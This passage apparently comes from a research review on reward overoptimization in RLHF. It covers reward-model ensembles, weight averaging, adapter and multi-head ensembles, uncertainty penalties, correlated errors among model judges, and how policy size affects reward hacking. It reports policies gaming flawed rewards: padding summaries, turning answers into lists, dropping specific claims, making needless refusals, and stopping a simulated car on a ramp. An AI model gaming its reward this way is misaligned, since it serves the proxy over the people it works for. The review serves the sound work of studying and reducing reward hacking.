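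The choice of evaluator may partly explain why the larger models showed no decline. PaLM 2 evaluated only the policies trained with 3B reward models, and its ratings showed more overoptimization under PPO than the T5 evaluator's did. Ensembles beat single models under both evaluators. In PaLM 2's best-of-n ratings, pretrain ensembles were clearly better than finetune ensembles on summaries, but not on dialogue.

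Ensembles of either kind helped only a little on the factuality task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that every reward model for that task shared an easily exploited weakness of rewarding short summaries.

### The hacks that survived

The team looked for behaviors that were far more common in the optimized policies than in the training data. These policies were trained with 770M reward models, either single models or a pretrain ensemble with the mean rule.

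In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the passages they copied from those posts became about twice as long. People had slightly preferred summaries that were longer and copied more, and the policy took both preferences to an extreme.

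Under the factuality reward, by contrast, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims gives the reward model less to mark as false, but it is also less informative.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembling fails here because all the members reward these habits. The evidence is strongest for the factuality task, where training against any of the members produced the same change. For lists, only three of the five members brought the share to about half, so a stricter rule than the mean might have reduced that habit. The analysis used only the mean as its example, and we can't infer from the minimum's lower overall scores how it would have affected the number of lists.

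One explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extend a learned preference, such as a preference for longer summaries, in the same wrong way.

Pretraining ensemble members separately can't correct a bias in the labels. Gleave and Irving recall a 2019 project in which a summarization policy learned to copy the opening sentences of an article. The researchers thought this happened because labelers under time pressure had treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. Any reward model that accurately predicted those labelers' choices would have learned to reward copying.

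A similar failure has since appeared with language models as judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from other models that evaluated its solutions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

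### Why the 2023 studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles only reduced it. The labels are probably an important part of the difference. In the Coste experiments, one gold model both labeled the training data and judged the results, so any bias in that model counted as correct. The researchers added label errors by reversing labels at random, which left no pattern in the errors for all the members to learn. Human labelers have consistent habits, such as favoring longer summaries, that every member can learn.

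Coste and colleagues used finetune ensembles, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker kind, so the kind of ensemble does not explain why the earlier result was more favorable. It does limit how widely the earlier conclusion applies, because finetune ensembles trained on human preferences overoptimized in many cases.

Training length may matter too. Coste and colleagues mostly ran PPO for 3,000 steps, with one run of 10,000, and tracked the gold score during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each penalty strength. They argue that a policy partway through a short run may not yet have earned all the reward available at its current divergence, so it may not have found the weaknesses the reward models share. The two setups used different models and batch sizes, so the step counts are only roughly comparable, and neither team varied one of these factors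 while holding the others fixed.

### Do larger models make more similar mistakes?

If ρ rises as reward models grow, ensembling will help large models less than small ones. The largest measurements of how ρ changes with model size come from general language models answering multiple-choice questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Sharing an architecture raised this rate by 7.6 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often than two average ones.

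Size had almost no effect of its own. With accuracy and other features held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a model's size added only about 0.1 points. Models that differed in size agreed less. Larger models therefore seem to share more errors mainly because they are more accurate, so a developer who enlarges a reward model to make it more accurate would probably still get more shared errors.

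In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They compared each model with similarly accurate ones from other developers and subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show by chance. The remaining similarity rose strongly with accuracy on two benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the increase.

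Neither study tested reward models, and the little evidence from reward models points the other way. Eisenstein and colleagues recorded how often two reward models picked the same summary out of 64. Models with the same pretraining agreed 59% of the time at 220 million parameters, 55% at 770 million and 43% at 3 billion. Models with different pretraining agreed 30%, 26% and 26% of the time at those sizes. Gleave and Irving found that disagreement between ensemble members predicted error modestly better as their models grew from 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

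Two models can agree on the best summary because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share an error. But greater accuracy should have raised agreement, and agreement fell instead, so errors within a finetune ensemble were probably not converging at these sizes. All of these reward models are small by current standards, and the trend could reverse in larger ones.

Recent studies of language-model judges suggest how high ρ can be in stronger models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The best single judge matched or beat the panel's majority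 vote.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On two collections of preference data, the figures were 3.4 and 2.9. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Repeated votes from a single model are much less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made of one Qwen3 model. Going from one juror to five raised the 1.7B version's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

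Putting these correlations into the formula gives the share of error variance that averaging would leave:

| Members | ρ | Left by five members | Left by infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated votes | 0.95 | 96% | 95% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 62% | 53% |
| Seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 51% | 39% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 47% | 34% |

The correlations come from right-or-wrong verdicts on ordinary items. The shared part of the error is likely to be larger on answers that a policy has optimized against the ensemble, because exploiting an error that all members share raises the combined reward more than exploiting one member's error. Still, the table suggests that a developer would gain more by choosing members from different model families than by adding members from the same family.

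Larger reward models can still be a good choice if they raise ρ, but ensembling them may help less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enlarging every member halves the error variance from 1 to 0.5 but raises ρ from 0.4 to 0.7. The error variance of a five-member average then falls from 0.52 to 0.38. The large ensemble is the most accurate of the four options, but ensembling removes only 0.12 of the variance for the large models, compared with 0.48 for the small ones. In both cases, scoring with the ensemble takes five times as much compute as scoring with a single member.

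## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

A full ensemble of five reward models needs five times the memory of one, in addition to the extra scoring compute. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter reward model occupies about 14 gigabytes, so five occupy 70 gigabytes, nearly filling an 80-gigabyte GPU. All five have to stay loaded alongside the policy throughout PPO. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) notes that reward-model training also has to be repeated for every member. A project's total cost grows less than fivefold, because the policy still writes each answer only once, and writing an answer token by token usually takes longer than scoring it.

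Researchers have therefore looked for methods that run only one reward model, or that store little more than one. The methods below all start from a single pretrained model, so none has the variety that Eisenstein and colleagues got by pretraining each reward model separately.

### Size against number

A single reward model with five times as many parameters as each member of a five-model ensemble needs about as much memory and scoring compute as the whole ensemble. Fine-tuning it on the same comparisons also takes about as much compute, since compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Coste and colleagues argued that the ensemble still takes less training compute overall, because a larger reward model requires new pretraining while an ensemble requires only more fine-tuning.

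This argument is weaker for a developer who builds on open models. The Qwen3 models that Raychev and colleagues used range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) lists finished reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series at 0.6, 1 and 1.7 billion. These models are already pretrained, so moving to a larger one only requires more compute for fine-tuning and scoring. The argument still holds for a developer who already uses the largest suitable pretrained model.

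Developers can also build an ensemble of separately pretrained members without doing the pretraining themselves, by fine-tuning one open model from each of several families. They still have to run every member in full, because the methods that save compute rely on members that share a pretrained model.

### Averaging the weights

In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the extra running cost by merging the members into one model. They fine-tuned M reward models from the same pretrained model and averaged them parameter by parameter:

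φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

Here φᵢ stands for all the weights of model i. To make the members differ, the team varied the order of the training data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network that training switches off at random). The members also started from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training.

Averaging weights doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, but it can work for fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model because their weights stay close together. Each member's score is then roughly the merged model's score plus a term linear in the difference between the member's weights and the average weights. These differences sum to zero, so the merged model's score is approximately the average of the members' scores. On 92,000 pairs of unfamiliar summaries, merging two models gave nearly the same accuracy as averaging their scores.

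When Ramé and colleagues swapped a quarter of the training labels, the model made by averaging weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did, and it was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network and an ensemble with a very large number of members. If a share p of the members learns to use some feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the weights gives it p², because each of the two layers keeps only a share p of the connection. A quirk that one member in five has learned therefore keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging and 4% under weight averaging. A feature that every member uses keeps all of its influence under both.

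Weight averaging can suppress errors that only some members make, but not errors they all make. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on the length of a summary, the merged model probably will too. The merged model also gives a single score, so disagreement between members can't be used to detect unfamiliar answers.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries with PaLM-XXS reward models and a larger PaLM-XS policy. A still larger model, PaLM-L, labeled the training data and judged the results. A policy trained with six merged reward models beat a policy trained with the most accurate single one in 79.4% of comparisons. That baseline was harder to beat than the average member that Coste and colleagues used. But PaLM-L's biases counted as correct, as a gold model's would.

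Merging delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The decline came later with ten members than with six, but PaLM-L's rating of the best policy was no higher. The last four members were less accurate than the first six, which Ramé and colleagues suspect is why the rating did not improve.

The comparison with an ordinary ensemble is less complete. To save compute, the team averaged the scores of only two reward models. The policy trained against this average declined early, while merging two models gave clearly better results. This is surprising because the two methods had similar accuracy on fixed pairs of responses, and it is one more sign that accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward model holds up in training. The team didn't train a policy against six separate reward models, so the results don't show whether merging six is worse than averaging their scores.

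Weight averaging is practical enough that Google has since used it in a released model, Gemma 3. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement learning stage used an improved version of WARM, with weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. Other rewards came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. Because weight averaging was only one part of the training, we can't tell from Gemma 3's quality how much it reduced overoptimization.

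### Sharing most of the network

An ensemble can keep its separate scores and still save memory if the members share most of their weights. One way to do this uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights frozen and trains a small correction to each weight matrix:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, with r much smaller than d. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Each member of the ensemble is one set of corrections, called an adapter.

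Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters on one base model and found that ordinary adapters were too similar. The adapters' disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved from 0 to 50 nats, but after that it was little help in telling good answers from those of an overoptimized policy.

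To make the adapters differ, the team stacked their A matrices and added a term to the training loss that favored a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stack's singular values. The norm rises as the adapters' rows become more independent, and a stack of five identical adapters would have no more independent rows than a single adapter. With this term, disagreement grew more gradually during optimization.

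The reward subtracts the standard deviation u of the five scores:

R = mean − β(u − ū)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and ū is the average of u over the answers seen so far. Subtracting ū keeps the penalty centered near zero and doesn't change which answer scores higher.

On Reddit summaries, Zhai and colleagues used a 350-million-parameter reward model with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and relabeled the training data with a 6-billion-parameter gold model. When the policy optimized the mean of the five scores, it overoptimized significantly. Adding the penalty eliminated the decline in gold score across four random seeds, although the proxy score ended lower. On dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter model for both the policy and the reward model, the method also beat ordinary RLHF by a wide margin. The dialogue result is weaker evidence because the gold model had only 3 billion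 parameters, less than half as many as the proxy. The team chose it because it was trained on more data.

These results differ from those of Eisenstein and colleagues, who got most of their benefit from averaging. Adapters on one frozen model probably share more of their errors, so averaging removes less. Their disagreement also comes from the small portion of errors they don't share, but a developer can magnify its effect by raising β.

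An adapter ensemble can flag answers that its five adapters score differently, but it misses errors that all five share because they come from the frozen base model or from a consistent bias in the labels. The disagreement may also be partly arbitrary, because the training loss depended only on the average of the five adapters' scores. One adapter could overrate an answer and another underrate it by the same amount without raising the loss. Zhai and colleagues compared their method with a single fully fine-tuned reward model, so it is unclear how much a full ensemble would have added.

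Adapters mainly save memory. Training changed only 4.53% of the parameters for the smaller reward model and 1.25% for the larger one. But each adapter alters the calculation inside the network, so scoring an answer with five adapters still takes about five passes.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, avoided the repeated passes by sharing everything except the last layer. The shared body F turns the prompt and answer into a list of features, and several linear heads Hᵢ each turn those features into a score. The reward is the lowest score:

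R = minimum over i of Hᵢ(F(x, y))

An extra head adds only a few thousand weights to a model with more than a billion, and almost no scoring time.

With a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and reward model, three heads reduced overoptimization compared with a single reward model. Under the 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the resulting policy scored about as well as one trained against three full reward models. The heads needed only one pass over the training data, compared with three for each full ensemble member. These results are averaged over three random seeds but cover only one reward-model size. A three-member ensemble is also a fairly weak baseline, since Coste and colleagues found that adding a fourth member helped noticeably.

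Heads can only disagree about how to weigh the features they share. If the body represents a padded answer in the same way as a thorough one, each head will score the two answers equally. Ahmed and colleagues knew that disagreement had predicted error poorly in Gleave and Irving's study, and suggested that this was because the summarization task there was less varied than theirs. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a separate copy of the whole network for each member, though Ahmed and colleagues described that ensemble as several heads on a shared body. Disagreement among even these more independent members was a weak signal of error, so the result is more worrying for an ensemble of heads than Ahmed and colleagues suggest.

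### Uncertainty from a single reward model

It is also possible to estimate how familiar an answer is without training several scorers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, did this with the features that an ordinary reward model computes just before its score. If e is the list of features for an answer, the uncertainty is

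U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = λI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ

The sum runs over every answer in the reward model's training data. The constant λ keeps M invertible, and b sets the overall scale.

Suppose there are only two features, λ is 1, and the training data consist of 100 answers with the features (1, 0). M then has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new answer with the features (1, 0) has an uncertainty of b√(1/101), or about 0.1b. An answer with the features (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b, about ten times as much, because none of the training answers had the second feature.

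A developer can compute M⁻¹ once, before optimizing the policy. Each answer then takes about d² multiplications, where d is the number of features. For d = 4,096, that is about 17 million, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process a single token.

The method can be seen as a shortcut for an ensemble of heads trained on the same features. Those heads would differ most in the directions that the training data do not cover, and the formula measures those directions without training any heads. Like the ensemble, it misses flaws that the features don't capture, because those flaws leave U unchanged. M also doesn't include the labels, so if long answers were common in the training data and labelers overrated them, the formula would still treat long answers as familiar.

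The formula may also underestimate uncertainty about a feature that both answers in every training pair share. Such a feature cancels out of every comparison, so the labels contain no information about its value, yet it makes M larger. The guarantee behind U assumes an infinitely wide network, so it is only a rough guide for real ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the formula in a synthetic experiment, where U followed the gap between proxy and gold rewards.

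AdvPO trains a policy against the plausible set of last-layer reward-model weights that gives the policy the lowest overall score. This is less pessimistic than lowering each answer's score separately. Suppose one plausible set scores two answers at 1 and 3, and another scores them at 3 and 1. Taking the worst score for each answer gives an average of 1, but either set gives an average of 2. AdvPO also measures the policy against reference answers, such as good ones written by people, so that pessimism doesn't stop the policy from improving. In human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and Reddit summaries, AdvPO did better than ordinary PPO and earlier uncertainty methods.

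The behavior-supported method described earlier, from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also uses one model to find unfamiliar answers, but in a different way. It keeps the language model's next-token output and adds a second output for the reward. The first output estimates which tokens could have appeared in the reward model's training data. Training gives any other token the lowest possible value and leaves the values of familiar tokens unchanged. At three model sizes, the combined model predicted preferences about as well as standard reward models did. This test measured only accuracy on held-out comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the protection against overoptimization changes with size.

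*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) replaces the single score with a probability distribution, which the model learns from the same kind of comparisons. An answer counts as uncertain if its distribution overlaps heavily with those of other answers. For example, two normal distributions whose averages are 1 apart share about 5% of their area if their standard deviations are 0.25, and about 62% if their standard deviations are 1.

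A wide distribution can reflect disagreement among labelers about similar answers, which a last-layer estimate ignores. The distribution may not be wide for an answer unlike anything in the training data, because the network also predicts the width and could get it wrong for the same reasons it gets the score wrong.

For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the output of a target network. A large prediction error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar, so the method lowers its reward. Letting the predictor use the target's word representations speeds up training, but if training can also change those representations, the predictor may pick up the target's biases.

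### One large reward model or several small ones

The table gives approximate resource use relative to one ordinary reward model, assuming five members, adapters or heads where the method uses several. Fine-tuning figures are the compute for one pass over the comparisons.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Memory | Scoring | Uncertainty signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model five times as large | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
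| Full ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Merged weights | 5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Adapters | Up to 5 | Just over 1 | About 5 | Yes |
| Heads | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Yes |
| Last-layer formula | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 | Yes |

A developer can apply any of the last four methods to a larger model, so they don't require a choice between model size and ensemble size. For example, a developer who can run a model five times as large could also give it several heads with almost no extra compute. A full ensemble still requires that choice, and none of these studies compares one with a single large model that uses the same total compute.

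The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared ensembles of five 770-million-parameter reward models with a single 3-billion-parameter model. Each ensemble had 28% more parameters in total than the single model. The ensemble whose members were pretrained separately roughly matched the larger model under best-of-n. Under PPO, with each at its best KL penalty, it did better than the larger model on summaries and about as well on dialogue. The ensemble whose members shared pretraining, which takes less compute, did slightly worse than the larger model on both tasks under PPO.

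Adding poor scorers can also make the result worse. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reports an experiment in which 13 small language models, with no reward-model training, each scored answers in four ways. In three of them, the model rated or ranked the answers. The fourth, FLIP, did not ask for a judgment. A majority vote over all four averaged 20.4% accuracy, compared with 34.5% for FLIP alone. The paper attributes this to small models judging unreliably, which added noise to the vote. The earlier formula for averaging assumes equally good members, though trained reward models should be more even in quality than these methods.

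A fair test of whether it is better to use larger reward models or more of them would hold the total number of parameters fixed. With Qwen3, researchers could compare one reward model of 8 billion parameters, two of 4 billion, five of 1.7 billion and thirteen of 0.6 billion, each set totaling about 8 billion. They would train all the reward models on the same human comparisons, then train the same policy against each set with several random seeds. People or a judge from another model family would rate the policy's answers at regular intervals to measure both peak and final quality.

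The researchers would need to run the ensembles both with the mean alone and with a penalty for disagreement, to separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of caution. They should also repeat the test with a larger total budget, because the better choice may depend on the budget, as it seemed to in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

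## Whether a larger policy wears the gains away

Most experiments on larger reward models and ensembles kept the policy at one size, so they can't show whether the gains would hold with a larger policy.

A larger policy could erode the gains in three ways. It might improve less when trained against the same reward model, its gold score might peak at a lower KL divergence, or the gap between its proxy and gold scores might be wider.

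A larger policy can improve less without exploiting the reward model more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small policy starts with a gold score of 0 and peaks at 1.0, while a larger one starts at 0.6 and peaks at 1.3. Both peak at 20 nats with a gap of 0.5. The larger policy improves by only 0.7, but it ends up better and exploits the reward model no more than the small one does. If it peaked at 10 nats instead, a training run that stops in time for the small policy would continue past the larger one's peak.

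A larger policy could gain less than a smaller policy from every reward model, but just as much from switching to a better reward model. To check this, researchers have to train each policy against both a weaker and a stronger reward model and compare how much the stronger one helps each policy.

### Two policy sizes in the 2022 study

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters by optimizing both against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. They found similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

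The 6B policy started with a higher gold score and improved less before its peak, most visibly under best-of-n. But the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, so by these measures the larger policy did not overoptimize more.

The team found this surprising because they thought enlarging the policy might move the peak to a lower divergence, as shrinking the reward model does. The 6B policy also diverged less than the 1.2B one after the same number of PPO steps, although the team had thought a larger policy might learn more from each step.

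The best-of-n result is easier to interpret because best-of-n involves no training. Its divergence depends only on n, so policies whose scores peak at the same divergence also peak at about the same number of samples. Any difference between the policies must come from the answers they write.

One possible reason for the smaller gain is that a larger policy writes answers of more even quality. Take the earlier model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus normally distributed noise. Let g be the standard deviation of the gold scores among a policy's answers, z that of the noise, and m the number of standard deviations by which the winning proxy score exceeds the average. Then

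expected gain in gold score = m · g² / √(g² + z²)

expected proxy–gold gap = m · z² / √(g² + z²)

With 16 samples, m averages about 1.77. If z is 0.5, a policy with g = 1 gains 1.58 with a gap of 0.39, while a policy with more even answers (g = 0.8) gains 1.20 with a gap of 0.47. The more even policy gains 0.38 less, a drop of 24%, but its gap is only 0.08 larger. Gao and colleagues didn't report how much the quality of each policy's answers varied, so this explanation remains a guess. Noise of this kind also can't explain where the gold score peaks, because it never makes that score fall.

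Their own hypothesis starts from a result by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy with the highest penalized reward is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This has the form of Bayesian inference, with the starting policy π₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If β is 0.5 and the reward model scores one answer a point above another, optimization multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e², or about 7.4, regardless of the policy's size. A larger policy would only be a better prior, because it imitates the human-written answers more accurately. It would start from a higher score without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

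The hypothesis fits the results but does not fully explain them. The formula describes the end point of training with a penalty, whereas these runs had no penalty and peaked before training ended. To apply the formula to them, Gao and colleagues relied on their finding that a penalty works like early stopping, which was one of the results they trusted least. Policies with the same multiplier can also peak at different divergences, because the location of the peak depends on the answers that the starting policy can produce.

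These experiments come close to the comparison needed because they pair two policies with two proxies of very different sizes. The 6B policy was 500 times as large as the small proxy and only twice as large as the large one, but the pattern was similar with both. The results show no sign that the larger policy canceled the advantage of the larger reward model. However, the team did not calculate how that advantage changed between the two policies. They also listed testing only two policy sizes as a limitation and said a closer study might find trends theirs missed.

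### Four policy sizes and a fixed judge

Raychev and colleagues tested a wider range of policy sizes in their creative-writing experiments. They trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against two 4B judges, one answer-only and one reasoning.

With the answer-only judge, every increase in policy size raised the gold rating. The 4B policy peaked at 1488 Elo at step 420, and the 8B policy peaked at 1736 Elo at step 450, so the larger policy showed no sign of declining earlier. Both peaks came near the end of training, so a difference could still have appeared with longer training.

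With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy again had the highest peak but reached it much sooner than the others. The table shows when each policy peaked under the reasoning judge and how much higher its peak was under the answer-only judge.

| Policy size | Peak step, reasoning judge | Lead of answer-only judge at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 | −134 to 49 |
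| 1.7B | Near the end | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | About 320 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8B | About 130 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they say they can't establish the cause from the curves. Weaknesses specific to the reasoning judge would explain why the early peak appeared only with that kind of judge.

The choice of judge also seems to have mattered more for larger policies, since the answer-only judge's lead widened as the policy grew. The lead should have shrunk if larger policies wore away the differences between reward models. This evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run per judge, and the intervals do not include variation between training runs. The two judges also differ in format and training method, not size, and the gold judge may favor the answer-only one.

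A developer limited to 12 billion parameters in total could pair an 8B policy with a 4B judge or a 4B policy with an 8B judge. The larger policy did better with answer-only judges, averaging 1645 Elo over its five best checkpoints, against 1513 for the other pairing. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. The parameter total doesn't include compute, which is higher for a judge that writes out its reasoning.

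In the fitted formula mentioned earlier, each doubling of the policy's size added 176 Elo with answer-only judges and 119 with reasoning judges. The formula adds the effects of policy size and judge size, so it assumes that doubling the judge's size helps every policy equally and can't show whether a larger policy reduces the gain. The experiments couldn't have tested this assumption, because every run used either a 4B policy or a 4B judge. No run trained the 8B policy with the 14B judge, which would have shown whether the 8B policy benefited as much from the larger judge as the 4B policy had.

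These ratings also measure how good the stories are, not how much training improved them. A larger policy probably writes better stories before any training, so its higher peak is consistent with the smaller gain that Gao and colleagues found.

### Training steps and KL divergence

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether larger policies peak earlier. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, while the 8B policy peaked early as measured in training steps. The number of steps to the peak depends both on how far the policy can move before its gold score falls and on how fast it moves.

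In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, d, the square root of the divergence, grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a small policy peaks at 100 nats after 1,000 steps. If a larger policy also peaks at 100 nats but has only three-quarters of the small policy's divergence at every step, it peaks later, after about 1,155 steps. Gao and colleagues measured a difference in this direction, with divergence growing more slowly for their 6B policy.

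The 8B policy peaked at step 130 and the 4B policy at step 320, but both could have peaked at the same divergence. That would be the case if d again grew in proportion to steps, and about 2.5 times as fast for the 8B policy. If d grew equally fast for both, the 8B policy peaked at about one-sixth of the 4B policy's divergence.

A policy that only moves away from its starting point faster needs fewer steps or a lower learning rate, while one that declines at a smaller divergence needs a better reward model. Raychev and colleagues list a single learning rate for all their policies, and a rate that suits a 4B policy may be too high for an 8B one. The saved KL values aren't enough to tell which problem occurred, and some are even negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

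KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of optimization. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal. If changes to larger policies are better aimed, 10 nats of divergence could reflect more optimization in a large policy than in a small one. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score would provide a useful third view, because the policy is trained to increase the proxy score.

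### When the policy is also the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a much clearer effect of size in direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ from it in their loss functions. All three use a fixed set of preference pairs and treat the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable has a reward of 0.23. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the rewards match the labelers' choices.

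The team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat those in the data set.

The smallest policy did worst. At the same β, it moved much further from its starting point than the others and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The two larger policies did far better. Of those two, the 6.9B policy was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO.

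The smallest model also relied more on answer length. For each policy, the team measured how much of the variation in its rewards length alone could explain. Length explained much more for the 1B policy than for the larger ones, and more when the policy had to stay close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features, which are misleading on unfamiliar answers.

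This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that larger policies exploit a reward model more, because in these methods the policy and the reward model are the same network, and the formula gives the reward directly from the policy's probabilities. Moving from 1B to 6.9B enlarges both, so the improvement could come from a policy that writes better summaries, a reward that captures the preferences more accurately, or both. Varying the model size within DPO can't separate these causes.

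DPO also differs from PPO in how the decline can arise. Its loss covers only the answers in the preference pairs and leaves the probabilities of all others largely unconstrained. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers, where one vote prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. If the starting policy gave these two answers the same probability, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equal. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 5% and puts 90% on the third answer, which nobody has judged.

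The decline still follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO. When fitted to GPT-4's win rates at different divergences, that formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the result doesn't show which formula is correct.

A policy's accuracy as a reward model was again a poor predictor of its quality. With DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. With IPO there was a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

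### Larger policies and handwritten rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept the reward completely fixed while enlarging the policy, but they wrote their rewards by hand instead of learning them from comparisons. They trained neural networks of different sizes on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic control and blood glucose treatment, and in an Atari game. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

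In five of the nine cases, optimizing the faulty reward lowered the true one. In four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

In one case, networks of different sizes controlled a car joining a highway. The intended goal was a short commute, but the reward measured the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the cars on the highway no longer had to slow down and the average speed rose, but the stopped car's passengers were stuck.

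Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In the Atari game, the true reward rose at first but eventually fell with longer training. In the traffic simulation, more precise control lowered the true reward while the faulty reward stayed about the same.

A faulty reward did not always lead to a bad result. In one version of the Atari game, the true goal was to score points, but the reward encouraged a plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, survived longer, and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

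More recently, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size in language models that also read images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-VL models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. An outcome-only reward checked whether the model had answered or refused. An answer-aware reward also checked how many words of a reference answer appeared in the response.

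A 235B model from the same family then judged whether each response showed reward hacking, such as a needless refusal. The last column shows how much of the hacking disappeared when the better reward replaced the outcome-only one.

| Policy size | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 40% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 50% |
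| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 24% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 35% |

Hacking fell under both rewards as the policy grew. At 32B, the judge still scored 54.9% of responses from the model trained with the outcome-only reward below those from the same model before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4% for the answer-aware reward.

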